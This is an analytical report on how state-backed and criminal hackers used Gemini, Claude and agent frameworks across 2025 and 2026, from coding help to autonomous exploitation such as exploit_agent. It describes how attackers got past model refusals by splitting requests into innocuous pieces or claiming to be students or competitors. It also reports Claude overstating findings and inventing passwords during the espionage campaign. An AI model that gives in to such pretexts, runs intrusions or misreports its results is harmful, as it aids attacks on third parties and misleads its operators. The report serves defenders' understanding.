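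To develop the tool, APT42 gave Gemini the databases' schemas, which describe how the data is organised. A schema doesn't have to contain anyone's records, and companies ask for very similar tools to search their sales figures. GTIG doesn't say how APT42 got the data or whether the finished tool worked.

### Requests that served later stages of an attack

Code and research can help hackers at almost any stage of an intrusion. In February, GTIG mapped the three groups' requests to the stages of the attack lifecycle and wrote that UNC795 relied on Gemini throughout. However, its most detailed description of requests from inside a victim's systems concerns a suspected Chinese group, which it described in November 2025 without naming.

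| Work after the break-in | What the attacker needs | What hackers asked Gemini for |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | A channel for sending orders to infected machines and receiving the results | APT41: help with the code of OSSTUN. Unnamed Chinese group: technical support once inside a victim's system |
| Internal reconnaissance | A picture of which machines and programs the network contains | Unnamed Chinese group: commands to list the programs running under Kubernetes, software that manages large numbers of them |
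| Lateral movement | A way from the first machine to others | Unnamed Chinese group: help with moving through the network |
| Data theft | A way to gather files and get them out | Unnamed Chinese group: help with removing data |

An attacker needs command and control at every stage of Mandiant's model after the initial compromise, because malware that cannot receive commands can only carry out actions planned in advance. The model has no separate stage for command and control.

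The unnamed group had also obtained access tokens for virtual machines on Amazon's cloud service. A service accepts a token as proof that its holder has already logged in, so whoever steals one may not need the password. The group asked Gemini how to use temporary tokens, and GTIG presumes that it wanted to get deeper into the victim's systems or steal data. Because the group already held the tokens, these requests are better evidence that it used Gemini after a break-in than a general question about cloud services would be.

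By September 2026, GTIG was also reporting such requests from TEMP.Hex. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), the group used language models to write obfuscated malware and to fix commands that it ran after breaking in. In February, GTIG had mentioned only the group's research on people and organisations. TEMP.Hex may have extended its use of AI since then, or GTIG may have seen more of the group's activity.

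### APT27's tool for managing a relay network

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that hackers associated with APT27, another Chinese group (which GTIG has called SHORE CASTLE since July), had used Gemini to speed up work on an application for managing a fleet of devices. GTIG thinks the fleet was probably an operational relay box (ORB) network, a set of machines through which attackers pass their traffic. The victim sees only the address of the last machine, and an investigator has to trace the connection back through the others.

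GTIG based this conclusion on two details of the application. Its code set a fixed maximum of three hops (machines that the traffic passes through), while an ordinary virtual private network (VPN) typically has one. The application also listed mobile Wi-Fi devices and routers as supported device types. GTIG took this as a sign that the network used 4G or 5G SIM cards to obtain residential internet addresses. Traffic from such an address can look like that of a private customer or an employee working from home, so companies may be less likely to block it.

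Neither detail is conclusive on its own. A delivery firm might also manage hundreds of mobile routers, but its software would be less likely to need three hops. APT27's involvement makes an innocent purpose even less likely. GTIG doesn't report an attack that used the network.

The project also widens the range of work that hackers use Gemini for. An application that records which devices are online never touches a victim's computer, and a group can reuse it across operations, so the time saved on it isn't visible in any particular attack.

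### How UNC795 could rely on a model that refused it

GTIG reports that UNC795 used Gemini several days a week and "relied heavily" on it throughout its attacks. It also reports that the group's requests triggered safety systems, and that Gemini did not comply with attempts to create "policy-violating capabilities". But the group would be unlikely to keep using a model that refused everything, so Gemini must have answered many of its other requests.

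Much of the explanation probably lies in how programmers work. They rarely ask for a finished program in one go, but ask about the part that they are working on. Suppose a group wants malware that steals recent documents. Its programmer could ask:

- how to list the files that have changed in the past year,
- how to compress them into one archive,
- how to send a large file to a server over an encrypted connection,
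- why the transfer stops halfway.

Someone writing a backup program needs all four answers. The finished program is malicious because it runs on another person's computer without permission, and the programmer never has to mention that. Gemini would be much more likely to refuse a request for a program that steals documents, because that request would state the purpose.

GTIG doesn't say that UNC795 deliberately divided its work to avoid refusals. The group may have asked about each problem as it came up, as other programmers do, with the same result. GTIG's statement that Gemini refused policy-violating requests is only partly reassuring, because GTIG doesn't say how many requests were answered or refused, or how much help the group got from requests that broke no policy.

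Other hackers got past refusals by inventing an innocent purpose. The China-linked hacker who claimed to be in a hacking competition later used the same story for phishing, exploitation and web shells. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group also known as MuddyWater, told Gemini that it was a student finishing a university project or that it was writing a cybersecurity article. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the competition prompts would have been harmless if a real competitor had sent them.

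Hackers who ask for help with code also risk exposing their own operations. TEMP.Zagros gave Gemini a script that received and carried out encrypted commands. The group had left the address of its control server and the encryption key in the script, and Google used them to disrupt its campaign. In February GTIG again credited attackers' "operational security failures" for some of its action against the groups that had used Gemini for coding, but did not say what the failures were.

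### How much the help adds for a skilled team

GTIG usually says that Gemini makes such groups more productive without giving them novel capabilities. Outside analyses of its reports mostly agree. OODA Loop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* said the February findings revealed no paradigm-shifting uses, and cited Hultquist's view that many countries still seemed to be working out where AI helps most. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which discusses GTIG's September 2026 report, described the current advantage as efficiency, meaning that operators spend less time on research and coding.

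The three cases fit this reading. APT41 was writing its own control framework before the last quarter of 2025, so it had the skill to read a README page itself. APT42 studied a flaw that others had already found. GTIG did not report a technique that was new to security researchers in either case.

Gemini could make a team more productive even if it helps with only part of the work, but the gain would be limited. If a hypothetical team spends half its time on debugging, reading documentation and similar tasks, and Gemini halves that time, each project takes three quarters as long and the team can finish a third more projects in a year. Even if Gemini cut the time for those tasks to zero, output would only double, because people would still have to do the rest. These figures are invented, and GTIG has published no measurements that could replace them.

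A one-third increase in output would matter to defenders. Antivirus software partly relies on recognising code that analysts have seen before, so a group that can rewrite its tools more often can evade it for longer. The hackers can also spend the saved time on harder problems. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that AI support lets attackers concentrate their people on the "higher-order strategic elements" of a campaign.

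The distinction between productivity and novel capability is also less clear than GTIG's wording suggests. GTIG classed the unnamed Chinese group's requests as productivity, although it wrote in the same passage that the group was unfamiliar with the cloud systems it asked about. Other hackers already knew how to attack such systems, so the technique wasn't new. But if Gemini's answers were good enough, this group could now enter networks it couldn't enter before, which is a new threat to the owners of those networks. GTIG similarly called TEMP.Zagros's move from public tools to its own malware "an evolution in the group's capability".

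This suggests that a skilled team gains most from Gemini outside its own speciality. An expert in Windows malware may save a few minutes on a Windows question but weeks on a first attempt to attack Kubernetes. The gain also depends on whether the team can recognise wrong answers in an unfamiliar field. GTIG doesn't report how often Gemini's answers worked.

According to The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*, several other AI companies have reported much the same over the past two years: state-backed groups use popular models to speed up their research and extend what they can do. Like Google, these companies can see what hackers ask but often can't see how they use the answers.

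Investigators of break-ins can examine a finished tool but often have to infer from its code how it was made. The security company Cisco recovered source code from a group it calls UAT-10147, including a Linux rootkit, which is malware that hides an intruder's presence deep in the operating system. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 deploys Spectre, a cross-platform implant with Linux rootkit and BYOVD capabilities* concludes from the code that the group may have written parts of the rootkit with AI. Neither recovered code nor Google's evidence of Gemini use shows how long the work would have taken without a model.

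The gains from AI are easier to see when hackers give it whole tasks. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) judged that the resulting arsenal would have been impractical to manage without AI. A criminal group, TeamPCP, used an AI coding chatbot and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials. The whole operation took less than six hours, according to GTIG findings quoted by SecurityWeek.

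## From AI assistance to automated attacks

APT31, a Chinese group, probably came closest of the groups in the February report to automating an attack with Gemini. It posed as a security researcher, then had Gemini analyse vulnerabilities and draft plans for testing specific targets in the United States. A person still had to decide what to do with the answers. By November 2026, Google was reporting attacks in which software made such decisions.

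### APT31's test plans

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), APT31's requests concerned three standard subjects of security testing:

- remote code execution, where a flaw lets an outsider run code on someone else's server
- ways past a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach a website
- SQL injection, where a website mistakes a visitor's input for a command to its database.

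Companies pay testers to look for all of these, so the requests would have been ordinary if the systems' owners had agreed to the testing. GTIG wrote that APT31 had Gemini analyse "test results" against the US targets. Taken literally, this means someone had already probed the targets and the group was past the planning stage. But it can also mean that Gemini only explained how such tests would work. GTIG doesn't name the targets or report a later break-in.

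In one case APT31 mentioned Hexstrike, an open-source program that connects a language model to security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to outside tools and data. This is the detail that suggests automation, but it is weak evidence because GTIG mentions Hexstrike as part of the scenario that APT31 invented for Gemini. The group may have been trying the program out, or it may have named a well-known tool to make its story more believable.

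### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a programmer adds a connector to some tools and a loop that feeds the results back:

1. The operator sets a goal. A controlling program sends it to the model with a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools, in a format that the connector can read.
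3. The connector runs the tool and returns the result as text.
4. The controlling program shows the model this result and asks for the next step. The cycle then repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit.

Suppose a company wants to know which of its web servers run outdated software. An employee using a chatbot would ask how to check, run a scan, paste in the output and ask what to do next. With an agent, the employee types the request once, and the model runs the scan and processes the results. If two servers don't respond, it can start a slower second scan, even though nobody planned for one.

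The feedback matters because long tasks offer many chances to fail. If each step works 95% of the time and a single failure ruins the job, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. If the agent notices each failure and retries the step once with the same odds, the figure rises to about 95%. These numbers are illustrative, and the second assumes that the agent recognises its failures, which it doesn't always do.

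Agents also differ in how much they leave to people. GTIG's definition requires only that a system works "without constant human oversight", so a system that stops for approval before every important step still counts as an agent. A "human in the loop" is usually a person whose approval or action the process needs before it can continue.

In February, GTIG saw growing interest in AI agents among criminals, state-backed groups and hacktivists, and considered UNC795's attempt to build a code-auditing tool a likely sign of this interest. It had found one tool, AutoGPT, advertised as able to create and maintain autonomous agents. GTIG had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild", but expected more such products to appear on the underground market.

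### Anthropic's espionage case

Three months earlier, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had published an apparent counterexample. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security tools through MCP. They used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

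Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Even an operation that is 90% automated can therefore stop if nobody is available to make these decisions.

The arrangement, in which MCP connects a model to a set of security tools, is the one APT31 had at least mentioned to Gemini. Anthropic, however, reported actual intrusions.

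Many security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's account. Nobody outside the company could check it because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that let others look for the same attackers in their own networks). Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, to say it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Dan Tentler, a security researcher quoted by Ars Technica, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Others pointed out that few of the attacks had succeeded and that the hackers relied on well-known tools.

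Some of the doubts are about how much the campaign achieved. Anthropic itself said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. An operator who has to check every result loses part of the time that automation saves. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

None of this shows that the campaign didn't happen. Anthropic could read the requests, much as Google could read APT31's, so it's in a good position to know that an agent was running the tools. The percentage is less certain because it depends on what counts as a piece of work. GTIG's February remark is consistent with Anthropic's account only if it is read narrowly, as a statement about advertised products or about what GTIG itself had seen, which does not include requests to Claude.

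### Automation by May 2026

GTIG's own evidence changed within three months. Its May edition includes automation of quite different kinds, and not all of it involved agents.

APT45 sent Gemini thousands of prompts about known flaws, and Google Threat Intelligence Group took the repetition as a clear sign of automation. A simple script can send such prompts one after another, so this was bulk prompting more than autonomous action by the model.

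Other hackers tried to make the model better at finding vulnerabilities. Some experimented with an add-on for Claude that contains material from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which the Chinese bug-reporting platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. The model reads relevant cases along with the code being examined, so it can look for similar mistakes without further training. Hackers also experimented with agent tools, including OpenClaw, alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems. GTIG inferred that they wanted to make AI-generated attack code more reliable before using it in real attacks.

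A suspected Chinese group went further and used agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. It ran Hexstrike together with Graphiti, a memory system that stored what the agent had learned about the target's exposed systems. Memory helps because a scan of a large company produces far more text than a model can take in at once. It also let the agent switch between reconnaissance tools according to what it had found. The group also used Strix, a program in which several agents work together, to look for vulnerabilities and confirm them.

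This is the first case in GTIG's series that plainly contradicts the February remark about autonomous tools. GTIG wrote only that the combination "suggests a transition" towards discovery with little human oversight. It described reconnaissance and the verification of flaws, and reported no theft or lasting access.

### The zero-day that criminals probably built with AI

The best-known finding of the May edition was a zero-day exploit, which GTIG found among the exploits of several prominent cybercrime groups that had joined forces to plan a mass attack. It targeted a flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after the password.

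GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and turn it into a working attack, though it didn't believe the model was Gemini. Its evidence included the style of the script, which had many textbook-style explanatory notes, detailed help menus and very tidy formatting. The script also included an invented severity score. Security organisations assign these scores to published flaws, so an unpublished flaw shouldn't have had one, and a criminal has no obvious reason to make one up.

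The style is strong evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have discovered it and asked a model to write the code. GTIG's other argument is based on the type of flaw. The developer of the administration tool had written a fixed exception into the program that contradicted its own rule about the second check. Conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, but this program had neither problem and worked exactly as written. A model that can compare what the code does with what the developer evidently wanted has a better chance of noticing the contradiction, but so does an experienced human reader. The argument therefore makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't prove it.

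GTIG told the software's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack. In September, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) called this "the first confirmed case" of criminals building a working zero-day exploit with AI, a stronger claim than GTIG made.

The exploit also came from AI assistance more than from autonomous AI. Nothing in GTIG's account suggests that an agent was meant to run the campaign. In May, Hultquist called malware that uses AI "mostly experimental", according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), and expected attackers to make more use of whatever they found to work at scale.

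### Six hours, with a person in charge

The credential theft GTIG described in September, which took under six hours, was an attack of that size. SiliconANGLE adds some detail about how it worked but attributes it only to a suspected financially motivated actor, while SecurityWeek names TeamPCP.

The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems. Its agents then followed prewritten playbooks to scan for credentials and collect them. The agents fixed failures and changed internet addresses without an operator's help. The traffic looked legitimate to outsiders because it came from the victim's own addresses. The operation compromised thousands of credentials.

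A person had still chosen the aim, and much of the method came from the playbooks. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* describes agents coordinating parts of an attack "under human direction". GTIG stated at the time that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, but it had seen a group with suspected links to China try to build something similar. The group used Gemini to design a framework that would do the early work of an intrusion by itself, such as finding out which services a target's machines offer. Google disabled the group's assets before it got beyond the attempt.

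Weeks later, on 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on dealing with "machine-speed intrusions", in which attackers used ARTEX and similar agent frameworks. These programs automate penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

### exploit_agent

The November edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group series describes a system called exploit_agent. Investigators found it on a staging server, a machine for preparing and testing software, that its operator had left exposed to the internet. As Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains, it could use several language models, some belonging to AI companies and some running locally. It worked in a continuous cycle:

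1. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after the makers released a security patch.
2. It worked out from the changes which flaw the patch had repaired.
3. It drafted an exploit for that flaw.
4. It ran the exploit automatically.

The method depends on the delay between a patch's release and its installation. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of open-source software, and the changed lines show roughly where the flaw was. The model then has to work out why those lines changed, instead of searching the whole program for an unknown flaw. Attackers have long done this by hand. Any website that hasn't installed the patch remains vulnerable to the resulting attack.

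Security people call such a flaw an n-day because it has been public for some number of days. According to Riley, GTIG believes attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days than to look for zero-days, since the material to search is finite. In GTIG's description of exploit_agent, "vulnerability discovery" therefore means finding flaws that the software's makers already knew about and had fixed.

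GTIG said it had never before seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities with no human involved. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, said this case differed from the one in May because the attacker had used models for every step, from finding the vulnerability to writing the exploit and using it to break into organisations. In May, a model had helped with the first two steps and people had planned the attack.

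Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, makes the broader claim that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion, but the words Otto quotes from GTIG cover only discovery and exploitation. In Mandiant's model of an attack, exploitation only gets the intruder in. The server also held scripts for later stages, including exploring a network, guessing passwords, installing web shells and removing those of rival hackers. But neither Otto nor Riley reports that exploit_agent decided when to run these scripts, so a person may have started them.

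People had also built the system, paid for or stolen access to the models, and presumably influenced where it searched. The same server held data from victims, so the operator had succeeded against someone. The data suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is less clear how many of the victims were compromised by exploits the system had written itself, and the press accounts give no success rate.

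A success rate would be useful, because a model can produce a great many exploits that don't work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the release of patches for two PHP flaws on 21 October. Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Faulty exploits are less of a problem for a system like exploit_agent than for a human attacker, because the system can try them on a live website, and a failed attempt has little downside apart from the risk of being noticed.

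That risk is real for now. Riley says unrestricted agents leave many traces, which makes the frameworks easier to detect. A careful intruder might try one password and wait a day, whereas an agent told to break in may try every method it has within minutes. Operators could presumably instruct their agents to be less conspicuous, though this would slow the attacks somewhat.

### How investigators read the Russian comments

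The code on the server included comments in Russian. One comment in a configuration file was an instruction to enter the models' API keys "right here, not in the chat". GTIG did not name a group or a state.

The comments support only Information Age's cautious reading, that a Russian speaker may have developed the framework, operated it or both. Otto's headline turns this into "Russian-speaking hackers". Hackers reuse one another's code, so whoever wrote the comments may not have attacked the French websites. Many Russian speakers live outside Russia, and criminals in Russia work without government orders. An attacker could also add comments in another language to mislead investigators, although the remark about the keys reads like a practical instruction, not a planted clue.

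The remark also sounds like something a coding assistant would write to keep its user from pasting a secret key into the conversation. If that guess, which rests on a single line, is right, an AI model helped build exploit_agent as well as run it, and the user was probably comfortable reading Russian.

### What "Stage 5" means

Google announced the November findings with the sentence "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Its analysts placed the threat at Stage 5 on a scale of autonomy. Mancini (2026), in The Hill's *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, describes Stage 5 as the point at which AI models have carried out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved.

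Here, "stage" can mean either a level on GTIG's scale or a phase of an intrusion, such as reconnaissance or data theft. The definition seems to conflict with the claim that exploit_agent had no human in the loop, but the two are consistent if the operator sets up and starts the system and nobody has to approve the individual steps. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, similarly told Information Age that the system was set up to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering each step".

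As Mancini words it, the definition also covers earlier cases. In the six-hour theft, agents scanned for credentials and collected them while a person was in charge. The September 2025 campaign reported by Anthropic would also qualify, and it began more than a year before Google announced Stage 5. The label therefore marks when GTIG was ready to describe the threat in general this way, and is a poor guide to when automated attacks began.

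### Other automated attacks in the autumn

exploit_agent was not the only evidence for that description. An attacker used CAIRN, an open-source framework in which several agents cooperate, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another ran a customised version of PentAGI, a similar program, from late August to early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. Inside IT's *KI-Agent entwickelt Exploits erstmals voll automatisch* (2026) adds CyberstrikeAI to the list of frameworks in real use. In these cases the agents automated particular steps of an attack. Otto also mentions a Chinese group that was building its own automated framework, probably for espionage.

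The attacks on PaperCut, an Australian maker of print-management software, show the scale such methods can reach. In late August hackers combined two flaws in its product before a fix existed. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day. Another campaign began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits. In one network they went from initial access to administrator rights over the organisation's Windows accounts and computers within minutes.

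A person can do all of this. The defenders' difficulty is that a person would rarely do it so fast in so many places.

### Which of the February judgements still held

Two of GTIG's February judgements were out of date before the end of the year. Its statement that it had no evidence of autonomous tools in use was outdated by May because of the attack on the Japanese firm. Its description of hackers as "beginning to show interest" in building agents also no longer fitted, since several were running them. GTIG had expected more such tools to appear on the underground market, but the frameworks attackers used in these cases were largely free programs written for security testing.

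The judgement that no state-backed group had achieved a "breakthrough" is harder to assess. Vanderlee told Information Age that the speed and scale of attacks with agents "fundamentally alters traditional intrusion dynamics", which is very close to the change GTIG said in February it had not seen. But the February statement was about state-backed hackers and propagandists. GTIG hasn't linked exploit_agent to a state, and criminals were behind the zero-day and the six-hour theft. The most likely exception is the suspected Chinese group that used Hexstrike, though GTIG described only its reconnaissance and testing.

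Whether the February judgement still holds also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Hultquist said in November that the attacks don't rely on "groundbreaking methods" and instead exploit unfixed problems with much greater speed and scale. The judgement holds if a breakthrough requires a new technique, but it probably doesn't, at least for attackers in general, if using a familiar one hundreds of times faster is enough.

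GTIG's view that AI mainly makes skilled groups more productive has held up better as a description of what most of them do. Costello thinks that well-resourced states keep an edge in long, targeted operations, and that smaller criminal groups gain more because AI does work they once needed a specialist for. Some figures from Anthropic point the same way. Among the people it caught using its models for cyber operations, the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. Much of the growth came from activities inside a victim's network, such as extracting passwords and moving between machines. Anthropic found that working across all the phases of an attack no longer takes the highest technical skill. However, Anthropic was rating its own users, and better detection could account for some of the rise.

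APT31 has a long record of intrusions and didn't need Gemini to explain SQL injection. An agent like exploit_agent makes more difference to an attacker who needs that explanation.

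## What the report says about Russia and about propaganda

In its February summary, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) says "threat actors" from Russia, North Korea, Iran and China used AI in late 2025. But none of the hacking case studies shows a Russian state group using Gemini, and Russia comes up again only in a short chapter on information operations, which are coordinated, deceptive campaigns to influence public opinion.

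Much of the press coverage missed this. The Tom's Hardware headline listed Russian state hackers among those using Gemini in all stages of their attacks. UC Today's *State-Sponsored Hackers Turn Google’s AI Into Full-Spectrum Attack Assistant* reported that APT groups from all four countries were using Gemini to improve their offensive capabilities. The mistake is easy to make because the report's summary mentions Russia just after a sentence about phishing and technical research. But GTIG also calls propagandists "threat actors", so the summary is accurate even if the Russian groups used Gemini only for propaganda.

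### Why UNC6418 is not a Russian example

The closest thing to a Russian case is UNC6418, which used Gemini to look up email addresses and then phished their owners in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. GTIG calls the group unattributed, though Russia is an obvious suspect. Other governments also want to know what weapons Ukraine has and how well they work, and criminals attack defence companies too. GTIG uses the phrase "suspected Russia-nexus" when it has some evidence of a Russian link, as it did for other attackers in May. It didn't use such a phrase for UNC6418 in February, so it probably had less evidence of a Russian link then than the choice of targets might suggest.

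In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group also left Russia out when it named North Korea, Iran and China as the states whose hackers continued to misuse Gemini. Its first count, which covered 2024, had included only three Russian groups.

Russian hackers may still be using AI, since GTIG can see much less of what happens on models that Google doesn't run. By September 2026, GTIG's Hultquist thought it safe to assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity’*.

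A later article, SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026), reports that Russian cyber groups now use ChatGPT and Gemini extensively to develop malware, set up infrastructure and write lures. The article is a short summary of a story in The Register, and it names no group and gives no example. It also appeared in June and describes current use, so it can't supply what is missing from Google's report on the previous year.

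### Russian hackers and AI in Google's other reports

GTIG and the press accounts of its work describe several other cases in which hackers with known or suspected links to Russia used AI. None of these accounts identifies the model as Gemini.

| Case | When reported | What the AI did | Model | Link to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | November 2025 | Wrote commands for malware during an attack | Qwen | Government-backed group APT28 |
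| CANFAIL | February and May 2026 | Wrote decoy code | Not named | Suspected, possibly the intelligence services |
| LONGSTREAM | May 2026 | Probably wrote decoy code | Not named | Suspected |
| UNC5792's Telegram bots | September 2026 | Helped to analyse Telegram channels | Not named | Group based in Russia |

PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency team calls LAMEHUG, is the best-established case in the table because GTIG names both the state-backed group and the model.

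The CANFAIL malware became public in the same week as the February report, which doesn't mention it. Paganini (2026), in *Suspected Russian hackers deploy CANFAIL malware against Ukraine*, writes that GTIG had identified a previously undocumented group that was sending the malware in phishing messages. The group targeted defence, military, government and energy organisations in Ukraine. It was also interested in aerospace companies, manufacturers with links to drones, nuclear research and humanitarian organisations.

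In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI had contributed decoy code to CANFAIL and to a second malware family, LONGSTREAM, which attackers also used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain a lot of this code, which plays no part in the attack and makes the program look harmless.

Suppose a malicious script has 20 lines that download another program and start it. An analyst who opens the file will quickly see its purpose. If the attacker scatters those lines among 2,000 others that check the clock and write log entries, the file looks more like a tool from an IT department. Using different filler in each copy also makes the script harder for antivirus software to recognise.

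LONGSTREAM is a downloader, a program that fetches further malware. GTIG found 32 places where its code checks whether the computer is on daylight saving time, which an ordinary administrative script might check once.

The evidence that a language model wrote the filler is stronger for CANFAIL than for LONGSTREAM. Comments throughout CANFAIL's source code explain that particular blocks are not used. GTIG attributes these comments to the model and thinks the attacker had asked it for large amounts of inactive code. A person trying to fool an analyst would be unlikely to label the decoys, but a model might, since generated code often includes explanatory comments, and the attacker evidently didn't remove them. For LONGSTREAM, GTIG relies on the large volume of coherent but irrelevant code, which a patient programmer could also have produced by copying and pasting.

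GTIG calls both families "AI-enabled", but in the use it describes, the hackers used the model only before the attack began. Padding malware with junk is also an old technique, with its own entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. A model makes the padding easier to produce and more believable. GTIG doesn't report whether the padding helped either program escape detection.

The September case is closer to surveillance than to hacking. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that UNC5792 experimented with AI models in bots that searched Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. GTIG hasn't linked exploit_agent to a government, so the Russian comments in it don't make it another state case.

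### Propaganda made with Gemini

The February chapter on information operations is two paragraphs long. GTIG writes that propagandists used Gemini for research, for drafting articles and other material, for coding, and for adapting text to the language and habits of particular audiences. People from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda for the internet and for print, including posters. GTIG does not list North Korea here, although Tom's Hardware wrote that all the state actors GTIG tracks were making such material.

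It isn't clear who the Russian users were. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), a GTIG study of pro-Russian influence campaigns, describes a system that includes government bodies, state media, intelligence services, contractors and self-proclaimed hacktivists. Some of them spread the Kremlin's views without explicit orders. So a "threat actor from Russia" could be an intelligence officer, an employee of a private contractor or a volunteer.

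These users made articles and other content with Gemini, but GTIG had not found any of it in circulation. This is limited evidence that the content went unused, because an operator can rewrite or translate a draft before posting it, and a printed poster won't show up in an online search. Sadowski and Wahlstrom also note that pro-Russian campaigns use emails, text messages and messaging apps, which outsiders can't easily monitor. Still, GTIG had no evidence that anyone outside the campaigns saw the material.

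GTIG also saw no successful automation. In the November 2025 edition, it reported that propagandists had asked Gemini to help them build tools to automate part of their work, but it found no evidence that the tools succeeded. By May 2026 they appeared "more successful in developing tooling", and more of them were using AI-generated narration on contentious political subjects. GTIG still hadn't found the Gemini material in circulation. Much of the May passage repeats the February text almost word for word, including the four countries and the posters, so readers can't tell how much of it describes new activity.

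Mitchell reports that the September findings were similar. Iranian operators used AI to write image-generator prompts for their false personas' pictures and to draft narratives that suited the government. AI had made translating, writing and creating personas more productive, but had not greatly expanded what the campaigns could do.

GTIG had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. Such a bot would answer replies and keep up an argument in character, whereas most propaganda accounts only post. Fluency is probably not the main obstacle, since a model in the romance-baiting experiment held week-long conversations and won more trust than a human did. An influence campaign also needs accounts that a platform doesn't shut down and people who want to talk to them.

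### Voice cloning in Operation Overload

Google found one set of videos on the open internet that propagandists had probably made with AI. The videos were part of Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that emerged after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to support the war effort. Its operators have since used it for other Russian aims around the world, according to Sadowski and Wahlstrom.

The campaign had long made fake videos that carried the branding of well-known media and other organisations. In the examples GTIG described in May, the operators seem to have worked as follows:

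1. They took a real video report, in the vertical format common on phones, in which a journalist speaks to the camera.
2. They kept part of it, so the viewer saw and heard the real person.
3. They attached a montage of other pictures.
4. They added a false commentary in what sounded like the same journalist's voice.

With this method, the operators don't have to fake a moving face, which is harder to do well than faking a voice. The viewer has already recognised the journalist when the false part begins, and only has to believe that the same person is still talking.

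GTIG only suspects voice cloning, based on how closely the added voice matches the original. A good impersonator could perhaps match it as closely. GTIG doesn't name the tool, so the videos don't contradict its statement that it had found no Gemini-made content in circulation. It regards the cloning as an improvement to the campaign's existing methods. It gives no figures for how many people watched or believed the videos.

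### Why output is a poor measure of influence

AI makes propaganda cheap to produce. RUSI's *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare* found that people linked to the Wagner mercenary group, pro-Russian hacktivists and online influencers often describe AI as a way to overwhelm opponents with volume. But a campaign can publish ten times as much without reaching more people. If a thousand people read a channel and most of them look only at the first few comments, 500 extra comments further down will change little. Posting more also gives the platform more chances to notice a pattern and delete the accounts.

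OpenAI has described what was probably a campaign of this kind. Its operators, who very likely worked from Russia, had ChatGPT write comments, mostly in English, for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian speakers. OpenAI was able to trace this material to real platforms, which GTIG had not managed to do with the material from Gemini. The campaign was unusually elaborate but appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

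Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes another Russian operation, which ran a fake research centre that claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, among other things. But a count of AI-written texts would have missed much of what the centre published, which appeared to be original work by local researchers, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

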